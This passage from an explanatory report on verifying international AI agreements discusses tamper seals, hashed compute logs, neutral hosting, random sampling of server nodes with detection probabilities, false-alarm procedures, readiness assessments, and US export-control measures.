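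Cankaya doubts that seals alone could stop a highly capable state, because such a state can secretly practice on copies of the whole monitoring system. The proposal therefore treats seals as one layer and also requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, who enters, which devices they touch, and the cables of the verifier's equipment. Inspectors would check the seals and the equipment at random times.

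Shared logs prevent the prover from deleting an alarm. The verifier's own sensor can send each event to both sides at once, and the verifier can treat a loss of contact as an alarm. Someone could still interfere with the sensor, so cameras should watch it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that an attempt to block or alter one appears on another's footage.

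Logs of what the chips are computing are much more sensitive. Cankaya's proposal protects them as follows:

1. Network taps copy the traffic of the AI servers.
2. The prover keeps the data, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover feeds the matching data into an isolated computer, which checks the hashes and gives only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the work was permitted.

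If the prover has changed the data, its hash no longer matches. Several small processors from different supply chains compute each hash and compare results, so the two sides do not need a single chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related approach that monitors the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world instead of each server, which leaves fewer devices to protect. Both approaches fail if data can leave by another route, so Cankaya adds sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals.

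### Neutral hosting

Another remedy is to move the sensitive checks to a building that the prover does not control. Imamura proposes that a neutral third party host the machines that audit secret software, and suggests cloud providers, whose data centers are hard for either side to enter. This could work well for two companies in a dispute, but it is less convincing for two governments, since one of them probably has legal power over the cloud provider.

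In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a data center that both sides verify and that can run tests without revealing the prover's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains how two sides could divide the work in a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers. The prover controls the room around them, supervises the operators, searches people on their way out and limits how much information leaves. This lets the verifier trust the result and the prover check that little else gets out.

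Such a cluster could rerun random parts of a training job and compare the results with the prover's claims. It would be far too small to do all the prover's computing, so the verifier would still have to check the main data center for altered nodes.

### How many nodes to inspect

Inspectors don't have to open every node. If a data center has N nodes, of which k are altered, and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered node is

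P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses every altered node. Inspectors may also fail to recognize an alteration in front of them. If they recognize one with probability d, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^k

The table gives the results for 300 inspections among 10,000 nodes.

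| Altered nodes | Perfect inspection | Inspection that recognizes half of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |

With the less accurate inspection, the team would have to open about 590 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered nodes. If only one node were altered, even perfect inspectors would have to open 9,500 to have the same chance of finding it. Repeated visits help if the alteration stays in place. Monthly samples of 300 nodes would have about a 31% chance of including a particular node at least once in a year.

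Whether a single node matters depends on the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses violations that use thousands of AI chips for months. If a prover had to alter 500 nodes, which hold 4,000 chips, inspectors who never missed an alteration would need to open only about 60 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Sampling therefore works well against cheating that requires many alterations, but poorly against the theft of a single signing key.

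Clean inspections, unlike clean records from the operator, should change the verifier's mind. Suppose the verifier again starts with a 20% suspicion, this time that the prover has altered 100 nodes. If 300 perfect inspections find nothing, that suspicion should fall to about 1%, or to about 5% if the inspectors recognize only half of alterations.

Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, inspection deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. The penalty therefore has to be about 1.3 times the gain if the chance of detection is 78%, but about 67 times the gain if the chance is 1.5%. Few treaties could make a threat of the larger penalty believable.

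These figures assume that the prover cannot interfere with the sample. If it learns a day ahead which 300 nodes the inspectors have chosen, it can swap or restore them. So the inspectors should choose the nodes after they arrive, with cameras already recording the racks. The figures also assume that the alteration leaves a trace. If the prover has stolen a key and removed its interposer, d may be zero, and only seals and continuous monitoring could show that somebody had been inside.

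False alarms matter more here than in an ordinary data center because each could become an accusation against a government. Checking 300 boards with 1,000 parts each could produce about three false alarms, or 45 if the software made errors as often as it did on Puschner and colleagues' chips. A prover that expects such errors can dismiss a real discovery as one of them. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that increases disclosure in steps and ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause in the use of the chips.

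### What the proposals require and how ready it is

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include verification built into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers inspections possible immediately, but says the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though labor-intensive. It rates using TEEs to prove what AI chips are doing two levels lower, as a method that still requires research. It says the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples, are not yet feasible.

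The proposals differ in how much protection they require. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tamper evidence is enough for the feature that controls which software a chip starts, provided inspectors check a random sample of chips. Some of the paper's other methods need tamper-proof server enclosures, and it lists designing and manufacturing these as an unsolved problem. The measures closest to being ready therefore need the most access.

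This probably explains why Harack and colleagues seem to disagree with Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) about whether verification would work today. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not currently verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. But Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that verification must protect those secrets. The draft treaty gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, bans groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites, and requires owners to switch off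 chips whose use nobody can verify.

Tamper evidence is much easier when chips are switched off, because inspectors only need to confirm that a sealed server has no power, not what it computed. The draft cites the IAEA's 23,000 seals as a precedent. That comparison is encouraging for machines in storage, but less so for working servers that technicians have to open for repairs.

### Objections over secrecy, cost and access

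Inspectors who can photograph a board can also copy its design, and a monitoring device on the network could steal model weights. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their treaty risks leaking sensitive information. Nuclear inspectors work under continuous escort, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests the same for AI, but an escorted inspector still has to see the board. The prover could reduce the risk by wiping a node's memory and switching the node off before anyone opened it, as long as the verifier watched to make sure nobody removed a device at the same time.

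Cost is a weaker objection, at least for equipment added to existing servers. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 each, the chips in the example would cost $2.4 billion, so the 1% target would allow $24 million, or $2,400 per node, for seals, sensors and inspectors. Replacing chips whose built-in security proved inadequate would cost far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

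The hardest objection is that a government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to a classified region, but exempting such regions from the agreement would make them the obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would help with new civilian data centers but does not settle what to do about military ones.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check chips without entering the building. An authority picks chips at random by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. A chip that has left the country will probably miss the deadline. They propose this for export controls, but it would also let a verifier examine a chip in the verifier's own laboratory. It would not reveal an interposer, because the interposer would stay in the server.

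### Pilots and legal requirements

No government is publicly known to have inspected a rival's AI servers for tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group, to run private safety tests using confidential computing. The pilot involved willing partners and tested a way to keep secrets, not whether a prover could tamper with the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a non-binding advisory brief, suggests that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

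American export law comes closest to a requirement. Foreign data centers approved under one licensing program must keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 but was still a bill when Avellar and Grunewald described it that summer. Nvidia is already developing location checks based on response times.

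These measures cover which chips exist and where they are, but do not require sealed servers, jointly made references or inspections of boards. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau accredit independent auditors to carry out inspections, because it has too few staff to do them all. No such accreditation system existed when they wrote.
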